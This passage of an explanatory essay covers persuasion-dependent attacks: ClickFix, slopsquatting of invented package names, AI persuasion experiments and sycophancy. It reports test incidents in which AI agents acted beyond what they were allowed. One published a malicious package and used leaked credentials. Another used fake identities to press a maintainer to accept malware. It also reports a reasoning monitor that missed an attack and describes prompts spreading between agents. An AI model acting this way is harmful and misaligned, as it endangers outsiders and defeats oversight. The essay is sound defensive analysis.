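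A patch for a software flaw removes the flaw from every computer that installs it. Installation can take a long time, and the median time between the discovery of a flaw and a working attack is now under 24 hours, according to Microsoft (2026), whose security testers also warn that a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Even so, an updated computer is safe from that particular attack. No update can remove a reader's willingness to follow instructions, though updates can make a particular instruction harder to follow. About a month after ILOVEYOU, Microsoft released an update for Outlook that blocked script attachments, and Apple now displays a warning when someone pastes a suspicious command into Terminal. Such changes are valuable, but attackers can keep the same story and change the last step, as they did when they moved from Windows Terminal to the Run box.

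Public warnings are the closest thing readers have to a software patch, and unlike a patch, they reveal little that attackers don't already know. But attackers can imitate warnings. The jdbgmgr.exe hoax was a fake warning, and soon after ILOVEYOU appeared, somebody released a version disguised as an antivirus company's alert about it. People who have learned to act quickly on every warning are easier to fool this way. Advice to check with a second source before acting would have helped against both fakes.

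A pasted command normally runs with the permissions of the person who pasted it. It can read that person's files and saved passwords, but it can't immediately do things reserved for administrators. NCSC's *Week 8* (2026), a bulletin from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, describes victims as in effect authorising the infection of their own systems. An exploit can give an attacker permissions that no user granted, such as full control of a server while nobody is using it. Both methods can still give the same access, since an exploit against a web browser may yield only the user's own permissions, and a pasted command may go on to exploit a flaw to gain more. But a pasted command gets its initial authority from the user, which makes it harder to detect, because the computer has received a valid request from somebody entitled to make it.

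ESET describes a relative of ClickFix called ConsentFix, which gives attackers access to a victim's account without getting the victim to run a harmful command. The victim signs in to a Microsoft account and then, as part of a false verification, copies a web address into the attackers' page. The address contains a code that the attackers can exchange for access to the account, without needing the password or a second confirmation on the victim's phone.

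How far an attack on a software flaw can spread depends on how many reachable machines have the flaw. In January 2003 the Slammer worm attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. The worm doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first and reached most of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable machines within ten minutes. ILOVEYOU spread much more slowly because somebody had to open each copy, and it moved from Asia to Europe and then America as people arrived at work. But it could reach far more machines because it needed only a common email program and a curious user.

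A computer infected through ClickFix does not normally show the lure to anyone else, so R is zero unless the malware itself spreads (Microsoft lists worms among the programs that ClickFix delivers). The number of victims depends on how many people the attackers bring to the page and how many of those comply. In April 2025, malicious advertisements on sites with free or pirated films sent tens of thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands, of visitors a day to various scam pages. If 100,000 of them saw a ClickFix page and one in a thousand pasted the command, there would be 100 victims a day. To get more, the attackers would have to buy more advertisements or improve the story. Blocking advertisements therefore reduces the harm in direct proportion, whereas removing some copies of ILOVEYOU could have stopped it altogether if that had brought R below 1.

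The last difference is in the risk to people who examine the artefact. An exploit can attack the inspector's own tools. In 2016 Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, found flaws in Symantec's antivirus products that an attacker could exploit by emailing a file, because the scanner opened it even if the recipient did not. By contrast, CHRISTMA EXEC was safe to read, and anyone who knew the programming language could see that it mailed itself to other people. ILOVEYOU was also safe to read as text, but every recipient had the complete program and could alter it. Within days people had sent out their own versions, including one that posed as a receipt for a Mother's Day order.

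The hoax had no code that an inspector could separate from the message. An office manager who read it to decide whether to warn the staff read the same argument as everyone else, and might forward it out of diligence. The risk was fairly low for someone who knew about hoaxes or looked up the file name. Reading a persuasive message differs from triggering an exploit because a person can finish reading and decide to do nothing, while a flawed scanner is vulnerable every time it processes a file that exploits the flaw.

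### Whether this is just social engineering

Security specialists already use the term *social engineering* for manipulating people into giving access or information. The idea of the Trojan horse is older than the personal computer, and companies have trained their staff not to open strange attachments for decades. On this view, persuasion-dependent execution is a new label for an old subject, and security courses already teach how it differs from software flaws.

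For the cases in this section, the objection is largely right. ClickFix and AI-fix are both social engineering, and someone who had seen CHRISTMA EXEC in 1987 would understand either within minutes. They differ from older attacks in degree, mainly in cost, speed and how well the story fits the target. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Microsoft's researchers likewise found no new attack methods in the uses of AI described in their 2026 report, only attacks on a greater scale and at greater speed.

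Differences of degree can still matter a lot. According to Microsoft's 2025 report, 54% of recipients clicked on the link in AI-automated phishing emails, against 12% for standard ones. For a self-mailing script, the same proportional increase in the share of people who open it would multiply R by 4.5. But Microsoft's percentages match those from a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues with about a hundred participants, in which the standard emails were generic and emails that human experts tailored to the recipient also reached 54%. If Microsoft's numbers come from this experiment, they show that AI can make tailored messages cheaply, but not that it is more persuasive than a skilled person.

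Some of the contrasts with software flaws are matters of degree. Both kinds of attack eventually run out of susceptible targets, become harder when companies redesign their products, and are somewhat risky to inspect. Two related contrasts are differences in kind. An attack on a software flaw makes a program break its own rules, whereas a program run by someone who has been misled follows them, and the two cases differ in who authorised the action. Installing every update therefore does not correct the false belief, nor does even perfect staff training stop a worm that needs no reader.

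In the older idea of social engineering, an attacker deceives a person. The idea fits less well when either is missing. Faulty code from a language model may have no attacker behind it, and the target may be an AI agent instead of a person. ESET notes that AI-fix-style instructions, which attackers currently write for people, could easily be adapted so that AI agents carry them out automatically. A person who has to open a window, paste the command and press Enter can reconsider at any step, but an agent with permission to run commands may not pause.

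## AI-written code that people run on trust

A person who asks a language model for a program has less reason to be suspicious than someone visiting a ClickFix page. The user chose the task and started the conversation, and code from the same model has usually worked before. Running the code takes seconds, but reading it closely can take longer than writing it would have.

Running a script without reading it can be a reasonable choice. Suppose that reading a script takes ten minutes, that one script in twenty has a bug, and that the user loses five minutes to each bug because they see an error and ask for a new version. Reading every script first would save an average of 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 minutes per script. Suppose also that one script in 100,000 does enough damage that the user loses 100 hours of work, or 6,000 minutes. Catching those scripts would save another 0.06 minutes on average, so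 ten minutes of reading would still save only 0.31 minutes.

Reading the script becomes worthwhile overall if the user builds it into a product with 1,000 customers who each stand to lose 100 hours. The expected saving from catching the damage is then 60 minutes, but almost all of it goes to the customers, while the user spends the ten minutes reading. The numbers are invented, but the example may help explain why people skip checks that would be worthwhile for the group as a whole.

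Running code tends to expose its bugs, but a Trojan horse can look the same as a legitimate program when it runs. Testing the code is therefore no substitute for reading it.

### How much of it developers read

Surveys and usage records differ on how carefully developers check AI-written code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 experienced developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Three-quarters said they read every line the AI wrote, and the group accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They were working on established projects they knew well, so they were probably more careful than most developers.

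In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey* (2026) of more than 1,100 developers, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to be correct, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it (recording it in a project's history). The other 52% include people who check most of the time. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reported, from usage records, that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. The share rose to over 40% among experienced users, who also interrupted the agent more often. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. They may still have read the code before *merging* it into the shared version of a project, but they could not have stopped a command that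 they read only after it had run.

A review might catch harm from several sources. A model may write harmful code by mistake. An outsider may plant the code, as in AI-fix, where an attacker's command looks like a chatbot's advice. Or an AI agent may produce harmful code and urge people to accept it. Invented package names begin as mistakes, but they become much more dangerous when an outsider exploits them.

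### Packages that do not exist

Most programs use *packages*, ready-made code that other people have published. Developers install them by name with a short command, mainly from the public registries PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, often with very plausible names. One model apparently combined the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, into "react-codeshift".

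This mistake does little harm while the invented name is unregistered, because the install command fails with an error. But anyone with an email address can register packages, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). If someone registers the invented name and uploads malicious code, the same command installs that code. The attacker does not have to contact the developer or tamper with the model. This attack is usually called *slopsquatting*, a term that comes from Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

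Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. They gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. Some tasks came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different package names in total.

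In April 2026 Churilov, an independent researcher, gave the same tasks to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were of packages that don't exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one. The best model of 2024 had already reached 3.6%, so the leading models had barely improved. The large gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least in this small group, since DeepSeek's open model had a rate of 4.8%.

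These rates may be lower than in ordinary use, because the tasks have been public since January 2025 and the newer models may have trained on them. But agents that can look packages up before recommending them might do better, and Churilov did not test any.

Invented package names are also easy to miscount, because Python code often refers to a package by a different name from the one used to install it. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct references as inventions. In November 2026 Churilov checked the names against the live registries and removed these and other errors, which lowered every model's invention rate by about a fifth.

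Smaller models, including those that people run on their own computers, can do much worse. The eight models tested in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended. Giving the models retrieved reference material cut the rate to 11.5%, but some other defences raised it.

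Checking that a package exists doesn't ensure that it is the right one. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested small local models on 300 prompts and found that half of the package names they flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Some of their examples, such as "pil" and "faiss", are also names that Python code correctly uses to import popular packages. In those cases the code may be right, and the developer's only mistake is installing the package of the same name.

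### Whether anyone exploits the names

An attacker would do best with names that come up repeatedly. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 invented names but account for 2,699 (42%) of the 6,363 mentions of invented names. Each came up an average of 26 times in about 200,000 answers. If real requests resembled the test tasks, a million of them would produce each name about 130 times on average. An attacker could not register all 104, because some belong to an organisation's reserved group of names and PyPI prohibits others.

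About six months after the test, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names. One package contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22. Since researchers and defenders also reserve names, most of these registrations could be harmless.

At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had hosted malware at some point before the registries removed it. This is a reason to distrust the suggestions, but it is weaker evidence of slopsquatting, in which attackers register package names that models have invented. Many of those packages existed before the test, so the models may have been repeating real names from their training text. Churilov studied registries, not developers' computers, so could not tell whether a model's advice had led anyone to install malware.

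Churilov's list of shared names was public by mistake from April to November 2026, which might have helped attackers. In the main comparison, nobody registered any of 87 published names, while people registered two of 101 similar unpublished ones. This is only weak reassurance about publishing such lists, because an archive containing the list had only 20 downloads and the comparison was too small to detect a rise in the registration rate smaller than from about 1% to about 10%.

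There is better evidence that people would install packages that AI models made up. The researcher Lanyado registered one such name, huggingface-cli, with harmless contents. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to the security company Aikido. Alibaba had copied the install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, registered the unclaimed package name react-codeshift before an attacker could. The name appeared in 237 code repositories, where it had spread through "skills", files of written instructions for AI agents. Nobody seems to have planted it. Whoever copied the instructions copied the mistake too. Aikido reports real download attempts, some by agents following the instructions.

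### The package that Mythos 5 published

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it real access. Mythos 5 found a document telling the company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist, so it wrote a malicious package and published it under that name on the real PyPI.

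PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then it had run on 15 real systems. Anthropic's first account did not establish who owned most of them, but Anthropic later concluded that all 15 probably belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check whether they are dangerous. These companies ran the code to inspect it, not because they trusted it. Even so, one company's scanner leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database.

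The figure of 15 is therefore weak evidence of how readily developers run AI-written code. No chatbot had recommended the package, and Mythos 5 did not try to persuade anyone to install it. This was an ordinary case of an outsider planting code, except that the outsider was an AI model. It also shows that a package can have many downloads without many people wanting it.

Anthropic first explained the attack by saying that Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation, but later withdrew that explanation as too strong. The model's written reasoning contained repeated references to the environment as simulated, despite plenty of evidence to the contrary. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. The model's reasoning during the attack contained a clear statement of that conclusion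 for only about 1% of the results.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with changes. Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention that they might be real, but did not significantly change what it did. When it was told outright that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet, it never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

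Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The software would have missed this attack because the same reasoning led it to judge that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did catch such behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

### The agent that argued for its own code

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, reported a case in which an agent tried to talk people into accepting harmful code. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do.

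In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project. The project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, had no connection with the test. The agent researched the people involved, created false identities and used them to press for approval.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to work on when he noticed the proposed change to a network-scanning program and posted a warning that it hid malware (Reuters, 2026). The agent replied from two accounts. The one that had proposed the change insisted it was harmless, and the other, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany, agreed. Demir said these arguments made him wonder whether he was accusing somebody unfairly, but he stood by his warning after checking with Anthropic's Claude chatbot.

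The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons". Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so it is unclear how much Demir's warning influenced the decision, though the maintainer eventually agreed with him in public. AISI says that a member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

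The second identity made one source look like two. Agreement between two engineers gives a reviewer more reason to take a claim seriously only if the engineers judged it independently.

People have used the same trick. In the XZ Utils case, discovered in 2024, someone spent more than two years winning the trust of an open-source maintainer. Meanwhile, other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged him to share control. The malicious code got into published versions before Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating slow logins. The AISI agent had a few days and failed, but an agent can make such attempts on many projects at once, using far less human time.

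The agent also sent messages and files to other people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. Some of these attempts targeted only AI readers, a method that worms aimed at AI agents also use.

### How often agents urge people to accept harmful code

Leading models have a measured rate of a few invented packages per hundred answers, though most of those mistakes do no damage. There is no comparable rate for how often agents press people to accept harmful code. AISI found unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. These counts don't supply that rate, because most of the 19 actions were not attempts to persuade a maintainer. If the attempt on the open-source project counts as one run in 43, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is from under 0.1% to about 12%.

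Even that range assumes independent runs, but later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. The conditions were also unusual. Every agent had a hacking task, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, since agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the information they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it remains unsure how far they recognised that they were dealing with real people.

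The rates were higher in Anthropic's simulated replication of its own incident. The models were given a hacking task they could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These figures suggest that training can reduce such behaviour, but they measure willingness to attack under pressure, not attempts to persuade anyone. The models took the harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

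Anthropic also searched some 481 million records from its testing and training for unauthorised access to outside systems. It found four incidents, and no others of similar or worse severity. Only a small part of those records showed any sign of internet access, so dividing four by 481 million would give a meaninglessly small rate. The search did not cover AISI's tests.

In real projects, agents already persuade maintainers to accept harmless code. *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (Apostol) reports that an agent using the name Kai Gritun opened more than 100 proposed changes in two weeks and got some of them into major projects without disclosing that it was not human. The agent then emailed maintainers to ask for paid work, citing the accepted changes as proof of its competence. Apostol mentions no malicious code, but the XZ Utils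 attacker also gained access through a record of useful contributions.

AISI reports no clear indication of similar attacks outside testing, but such attacks could be hard to recognise. Demir thought the agent was a human hacker until AISI contacted him, and AISI discovered the activity through a general alert about network traffic. If a criminal's agent had done the same, the maintainer would probably have recorded it as an attempt by a person.

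## How far a text can compel its reader

The agent that pressed a maintainer to accept its code failed because the maintainer said no. Some artefacts take effect whether or not the reader says no. *Compulsion* is an effect on the reader that does not depend on the reader's decision. Other kinds of influence work through a decision and differ in what they do to it:

- *Compulsion* bypasses the decision. A flashing image gives somebody with photosensitive epilepsy a seizure.
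- *Coercion* attaches a penalty to one of the options. An email threatens to publish the recipient's private photographs unless the recipient pays.
- *Deception* supplies a false belief. A ClickFix page tells the visitor that a command will repair the computer.
- *Manipulation* exploits something other than a good reason, such as haste or embarrassment, and need not involve a falsehood. A charity encloses a coin with its appeal so that readers feel they owe something in return.
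- *Persuasion* offers reasons that the reader can weigh. A neighbour explains why she opposes a new road, and the listener comes to agree.

Real artefacts often combine different ways of compelling a reader. The luck letter contained a threat, like blackmail, but no sender could cause the bad luck it described, so the threat worked only on readers who believed it.

An artefact compels its reader if it works even on someone who knows exactly what it is and has resolved not to go along with it. The ClickFix page fails with this reader. The blackmail can still harm the reader, who can nevertheless refuse and take the consequences. Only the flashing image compels, because it causes the seizure whatever the reader has decided.

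### The 1997 broadcast and the fictional image

On 16 December 1997, an episode of the cartoon Pokémon on Japanese television filled much of the screen with red and blue, alternating at 12 cycles a second. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024) reports that 685 children went to hospital. Regular flashing can make large groups of neurons in the visual part of the brain fire at the same time. In people with photosensitive epilepsy, the mechanisms that normally prevent this may not work properly. Bostrom calls such a risk a neuropsychological hazard.

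Most of the victims had no reason to be careful. *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* reports that 76% of them had never had a seizure before. Even a viewer who knows the danger may not look away in time, because a visual reaction takes at least 160 milliseconds, long enough for a video at 60 frames a second to show nine frames. People have also used flashing images as weapons. In 2008 attackers posted them on the Epilepsy Foundation's forums, and a journalist named Eichenwald later had a seizure when he opened a message containing one.

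An image can compel a viewer, but few people are susceptible. About one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy. Even when doctors test for photosensitivity with flashing lights far brighter than an ordinary screen, only an estimated 0.3% to 8% of people show an abnormal brain response. The image can cause a seizure, but it doesn't make the viewer paste a command or send the clip to friends. The clip reached a second audience that evening because news programmes chose to show it again, and more people then sought medical help.

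Reports eventually covered more than 12,000 children. Radford and Bartholomew argue in *Pokémon Contagion* that photosensitive epilepsy accounts for a tiny fraction of these cases and that most were mass psychogenic illness, in which anxiety produces real symptoms that spread through a group. The timing supports them, because according to Live Science's *Cartoon Seizures*, accounts of thousands of affected pupils appeared only after heavy news coverage and after the children had mixed at school. Some of the headaches and dizziness may have come from the screen, so the exact split is uncertain.

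The anxious children are a borderline case because they did not choose their symptoms either, but those symptoms depended on what they believed. A child who had learned that almost nobody was at risk would probably have felt better, whereas the same knowledge would not help a person whose neurons are already firing in step.

David Langford's short story "BLIT" (Interzone, September/October 1988, according to his website Ansible) imagines an extreme case of compulsion, an image that kills whoever sees it. A terrorist sprays the image, called the Parrot, on walls and protects himself with goggles that distort his view. After his arrest, he cannot stop himself from piecing the image together from the distorted fragments he remembers, and he dies in his cell. One theory in the story is that the image acts as a program the human brain cannot safely run.

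The detail about memory has a faint real counterpart: Jordan and Vanderheiden mention a report of one person who could respond to merely imagining flashes. The Parrot's universal effect has no real counterpart. A software exploit works on every computer with the same flawed program, but people's brains differ, and the guidelines on flashing images accept that these differences prevent any threshold from protecting everybody. The Parrot, like the cartoon, also only disables its viewers. An image that made people carry out a particular instruction would need a mechanism that neither the story nor the epilepsy research describes.

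### Copycat suicide

News reports about suicide are a harder case because they are followed by behaviour, not just symptoms. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues combined the results of studies that compared suicide rates before and after such reports (*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*). After coverage of a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%, from 14 studies that typically covered four weeks). Where the coverage named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. For general reporting on suicide, each additional article was associated with a 0.2% change, which is indistinguishable from zero.

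These studies are observational, and their results varied a lot. The researchers found signs that studies showing no effect were less likely to be published. The 30% may also include people who would otherwise have died in another way.

If the 13% is roughly right, the harm is serious, but it does not look like compulsion. Suppose that 500 people a month die by suicide in a country and that ten million see the coverage. A 13% rise means 65 more deaths, or about one for every 150,000 people who saw it. Unlike seizures caused by a flickering screen, the effect also depends on what the story means to its readers. According to *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect*, a literature review, imitation mainly follows the deaths of entertainers and political figures rather than notorious villains or the business elite. Stories about people who coped with a suicidal crisis can prevent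 deaths, as *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* notes.

The coverage seems to make some readers who are already close to a decision more likely to choose one option. Calling this persuasion would also be misleading, because the journalist usually wants nobody to follow the example and a person in a crisis may be unable to weigh reasons.

### AI against expert persuaders

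*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence on deliberate persuasion. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a randomly assigned partner, and rated it again. The partner was either a person or an AI model, and participants did not learn which. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

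The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters had been world champions. They chose the issues, had paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
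| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points. Of the participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points. The debaters had averaged 54 words a message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Limiting the AI to the debaters' pace and length removed its lead, and it then did as well as the coached debaters, give or take 1.7 points.

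The extra words mattered mainly because they contained more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the experimental groups, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had made things up. These findings are based on group averages, so they do not establish that each claim adds to the effect, and a long list of claims may simply look like a strong case.

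### Opinions and actions

Donating money asks more of people than agreeing with a policy does. In the fourth experiment, 2,888 participants each received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, some to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for this charity for years, and some to a control chatbot. Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

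The AI was therefore more than three times as effective, though the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Much of the lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. That 6-point difference is more relevant to an artefact meant to get its reader to run a program, because the reader either runs the program or doesn't.

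Changing people's opinions also does not guarantee a change in their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two effects were uncorrelated and conversations full of information did less to move people to political action. So for the donation test they had the AI use a different strategy, explaining what a donation would achieve.

Most of the change did not last. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, 2,782 participants rated the proposals again. In this group, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The 0.4 is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation test, participants got another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave. A brief effect is still enough for some purposes, such as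 getting a person to paste a command, which takes only a few seconds.

The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to chat with a stranger, and the canvassers had to type. A friend, or a salesperson talking in person, might do better against an AI than the canvassers did.

### How a chatbot can mislead a rational user

A chatbot can also lead people into false beliefs unintentionally. In 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe after weeks of conversation with a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe. He followed its advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen. A *sycophantic* chatbot tends to agree with whatever the user thinks. An ideal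 Bayesian is an imaginary reasoner who revises every belief exactly as probability theory requires.

In the model, the user is undecided between two claims, for example that vaccines are safe, which is true, and that they are dangerous. She gives each a probability of 50%. Every round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the claims, with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
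2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports a piece of evidence.
4. The user revises her belief.

With probability π, the chatbot replies sycophantically, reporting whatever best supports the claim the user has just voiced, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it replies impartially, reporting one of the two pieces at random. The user assumes that every reply is impartial.

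Each reply that points the wrong way multiplies a user's odds on the false claim by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5, and each reply that points the right way divides them by 1.5. Chandra and colleagues count a user as deluded once she is 99% sure of the false claim. If she starts at even odds, that takes twelve more wrong replies than right ones, because 1.5^11 is about 86 and 1.5^12 is about 130. With an impartial chatbot, her chance of ever reaching that threshold is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%.

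Sycophancy creates a feedback loop. A single wrong reply raises the simulated user's belief in the false claim to 60%. She is then more likely to voice it, and a sycophantic chatbot will support it again. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π, the rate of sycophancy. The share of deluded users was significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1, and it reached one half at π = 1, where replies carry no information about the world. Based on earlier measurements, they put the rate for leading models at roughly 50% to 70%.

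Suppose now that the chatbot may report only true evidence. It can still choose. If the user voices the false claim, a chatbot with π = 1 can support her unless both pieces of evidence point to the truth, so she gets a wrong-pointing reply with probability 1 − (3/5)^2 = 64%. If she voices the true claim, she gets one only when both pieces point the wrong way, which has probability (2/5)^2 = 16%. With p for her belief in the false claim, the overall probability is

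0.64p + 0.16(1 − p) = 0.16 + 0.48p.

At p = 50% this is 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. Once p is above about 71%, it passes 50%, and the true facts she hears tend to lead her further from the truth. Over the whole sequence, she has about a 15% chance of ending up deluded if the conversation has no time limit. The restriction to facts helps a lot, but it leaves the rate far above 0.8%.

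Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates π from its replies. She becomes deluded much less often. When π is high, she soon notices that the chatbot always agrees with her and discounts what it says. At moderate values, from 0.1 to 0.5, the replies are informative often enough that she keeps learning from them, and some users still become deluded by chance. A chatbot restricted to facts is more dangerous to this user than one that invents things, probably because selected facts leave fewer signs of bias. Torres also came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but continued anyway.

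The model contains no human data. Its user hears about the world only from the chatbot and cannot ask a doctor or end the chat, so real people may be safer in some ways, though they may be more gullible in others. The model is best read as showing that careful reasoning is not enough protection when someone else selects the evidence. It also does not cover whether a deluded user will pass the belief on, as some users of spiral personas have done.

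### Whether a text could be irresistible

If AI already persuades better than champion debaters, more capable systems might go much further. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Persuasive power rises with capability.
2. Persuasive power has no low ceiling.
3. So a capable enough system could write text that almost every reader obeys.

The history supports the first premise. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an AI debating system that could not match professional debaters in 2021, and a 2023 review that found AI no more persuasive than people on average. By 2026 the models had beaten every group of experts in their experiments. But the restricted AI only tied with the coached debaters, which suggests that the lead came from writing more in less time rather than from choosing better words. Greater intelligence may not add much to that advantage, because a model that answers in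 under a second gains little from more speed, and people can read only so fast.

In support of the second premise, none of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average, so human skill is evidently not the limit. But the effect seems to grow ever more slowly as the amount of information increases. Hackenburg and colleagues fit it to the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings and added 4.2 points, or 2.6 per doubling. At that rate, raising the AI's effect from 13 points to 50 would take fourteen more doublings, or over half a million claims in one conversation. This extrapolation is crude and covers only one method. A system that knew its reader well, or talked to the same person every day for a year, might not follow this curve, and none of these experiments tested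 that.

The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true. A compliance rate can rise with every new model without ever passing 60%. Readers also differ, and the last to resist are likely to have the firmest reasons or the least interest in reading on. The measured outcomes also fall far short of obedience. About half of the people who had opposed a proposal still did not support it after a conversation with the AI, and nobody could lose more than a £1 bonus in the donation test.

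The delusion model unexpectedly gives the argument some support. Its sycophantic chatbot has no aim of its own, but suppose it aimed to convince the user of the false claim and reported evidence for it whenever it had any. Even if it could report only true facts, it would have such evidence in 64% of rounds, whatever the user said. A user who assumed the chatbot was impartial would almost certainly become 99% sure of the false claim, after about 43 rounds on average. Near-certain persuasion is therefore possible in principle, at least for beliefs, but only if the reader trusts the source completely and consults no other. Making the writer more capable does not by itself produce such readers.

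An attacker seldom needs nearly irresistible text. If each of a hundred employees independently has a 5% chance of running a harmful program, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Persuading one particular person through repeated attempts is harder, because someone who refuses once will probably refuse again for the same reasons.

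## Prompts that spread from one AI agent to another

An ordinary email program can display a message that tells its reader to forward it, but the program will not obey, because it treats the message as data and takes its instructions from its own code. A language model instead receives the owner's instructions, the user's request, the emails and web pages it processes, and the results from its tools as text in one long input. Developers label the parts and train models to give the owner's instructions priority, but any part can influence what the model writes next. The model may therefore follow an order in a stranger's email as if it came from the owner.

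An agent can send its output to other agents, and this allows a self-replicating prompt to go through a cycle:

1. An agent reads text that contains the prompt.
2. The model repeats the prompt in its output.
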